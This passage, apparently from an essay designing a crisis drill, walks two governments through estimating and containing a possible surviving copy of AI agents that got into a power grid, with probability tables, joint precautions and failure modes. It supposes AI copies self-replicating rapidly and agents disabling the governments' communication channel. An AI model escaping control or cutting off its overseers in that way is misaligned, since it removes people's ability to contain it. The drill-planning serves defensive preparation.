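| If so, a copy is still running | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Overall | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Country A shows Country B the test's configuration file, which contains a faulty connection to the internet. This makes an accident more believable, so Country B lowers its first answer. Country B shows Country A its record of the file transfer. Country A finds a matching command in the laboratory's logs and raises both of its answers.

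The gap between the two teams' estimates has shrunk from 0.37 to 0.17, but the average is still 0.265, so the teams may be no closer to the truth. To find out, the organisers, who know whether the scenario contains a surviving copy, should run it with several pairs of teams and have half the pairs skip comparing reasons. They can then check whether the pairs that compare reasons are wrong less often or only agree more.

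*Hour 24.* The two governments issue a joint statement. It covers:

- what they agree on: the laboratory's agents were in the grid, and the laboratory has stopped all those it knows of
- where they differ: Country A puts the chance of a surviving copy at 0.18 and Country B at 0.35
- why they differ: they disagree mainly about whether a faulty connection explains everything the agents did
- what would change their minds: the discovery of a copy, or a thorough search that finds none
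- what they will do until hour 72, and that these measures then end unless both renew them

A single compromise figure would hide the disagreement, and each government would probably keep using its own in private. The list of what would change their minds is the most useful part, because by writing it both governments commit to an interpretation of the evidence before it comes in.

### Precautions that both sides can accept

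At hour 24, Country A will not join in shutting down every server that might hold a copy, because it puts the probability at 0.18 and would need it to be above 0.40. The two countries could do something smaller, such as taking the servers that the test account accessed off the internet for 48 hours. Suppose Country A loses 2 and Country B loses 1 by doing this, and it would avert a fifth of the possible loss of 100, or 20. Country A expects to save 0.18 × 20, or 3.6, and Country B expects to save 0.35 × 20, or 7. Each expects to save more than it loses, so they can act together without agreeing on the probability.

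At hour 12, Country A would have refused even this, because it then expected to save only 0.08 × 20 = 1.6, less than the cost of 2. Comparing reasons was therefore worth eight hours of the engineers' time, though the two governments still disagreed widely.

A precaution counts as reversible only if someone has checked how to reverse it. Disconnected servers can be reconnected in minutes. An agent can be resumed if the teams pause it and save its memory, but deleting it is permanent and removes evidence. Manual control of substations is easy to end but hard to sustain, because the operators need sleep. Disconnecting the servers might also alert a capable agent that people are looking for it, so the teams should disconnect them all at once.

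The expiry date makes the measure easier for Country A to accept. Governments renew temporary measures out of habit, so this one should end by default.

By hour 72, engineers have searched the disconnected servers and found no surviving copy. Both sides agreed beforehand that the search had an 80% chance of finding a copy if there was one, so Country A's estimate falls from 0.18 to 0.04, and Country B's from 0.35 to just under 0.10. Country B's estimate is also below the level at which it would want a full shutdown.

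The two countries now disagree about whether to extend the precaution. If another 48 hours would cost as much and avert as much harm as before, Country B would still gain about 0.9, but Country A would lose about 1.2. Country B's gain is too small to compensate Country A for continuing. A fair compromise would be to keep offline only the few servers that exchanged traffic with the grid and reconnect the rest.

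If the search had found a copy, both estimates would have risen to nearly 1. Country A would then be willing to join a full shutdown as long as it thought Country B at least 40% likely to do the same. At hour 24, Country B should have put the probability of finding a copy at 0.35 × 0.8, or 28%, so some runs of the drill should include that result.

Exercises can be dangerous. In 1979 a simulated attack got into NORAD's live display, and in 1983 NATO's rehearsal alarmed some people listening to it. The teams should mark every message as an exercise, use equipment separate from the real line, and tell both militaries the dates. The officers can test the real line by sending a routine message at an agreed time each day.

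### How the drill could fail

*The laboratory withholds its logs.* It might cite trade secrets or an unfixed flaw in someone else's software. The first sign would be a missing hash at hour 6. At hour 12, Country A's page of reasons would rest on the laboratory's assurances instead of its records. At hour 20, the estimates would still be about 0.08 and 0.45, because Country A could not match the file transfer to a command and Country B would not have seen the configuration file. Country A would so refuse the joint precaution, and Country B could protect only its own networks.

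Country B also needs to know whether the company or the government is responsible. Country A could send Country B a copy of its order to preserve the records, and the joint statement could list what Country A requested and did not get. If Country A's law gives it no power to demand the logs, the two countries will learn that in the drill rather than during a real event.

*One side suspects a trick.* Country B might think that Country A only pretended to search the servers. Suppose it gives this a 50% chance and assumes that a sham search would always report finding nothing. After a search that reported nothing, its estimate would fall only from 0.35 to about 0.24, and it would still want a full shutdown. Country A's engineers would feel that no evidence could satisfy Country B, and they would be partly right.

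If players became suspicious, their written reasons would start to discuss the other government's motives more than the agents, and their estimates would barely move when strong evidence arrived. One remedy is for the cloud company to hide harmless dummy copies on ten of the servers without telling the searchers which ones. If the searchers find about eight, Country B has grounds to believe both that they searched and that their 80% figure was roughly right. Organisers could also secretly instruct one team to cheat in a few runs, so that players learn what deception looks like and how often they wrongly suspect an honest partner.

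*The event moves faster than the procedure.* Suppose one copy of the AI escaped at hour 0. If the number of copies doubles every two days, there will be about three at hour 72, and a three-day procedure is quick enough. If it doubles every six hours, there will be 16 at hour 24 and 4,096 at hour 72, and the joint statement will be out of date by the time it is signed.

The teams should watch for a list of affected servers that grows between one step and the next. A list can also grow because people are searching harder, so the teams should record when each copy started running as well as when someone found it. The governments could agree that if the number of running copies doubles within six hours, they will disconnect the servers at once and compare reasons afterwards. They need to agree beforehand because at hour 6 Country A's own estimate was only 0.05, and a government that is almost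 sure nothing is wrong will want to wait for the next meeting.

The agents could also disable the channel, or the officer at one end might not answer. The governments should decide in advance how to respond to silence. For example, they could agree that if Country B hears nothing for two hours, it may disconnect servers on its own territory, and Country A will not treat this as a hostile act. A drill can test this by having one team ignore the first message.
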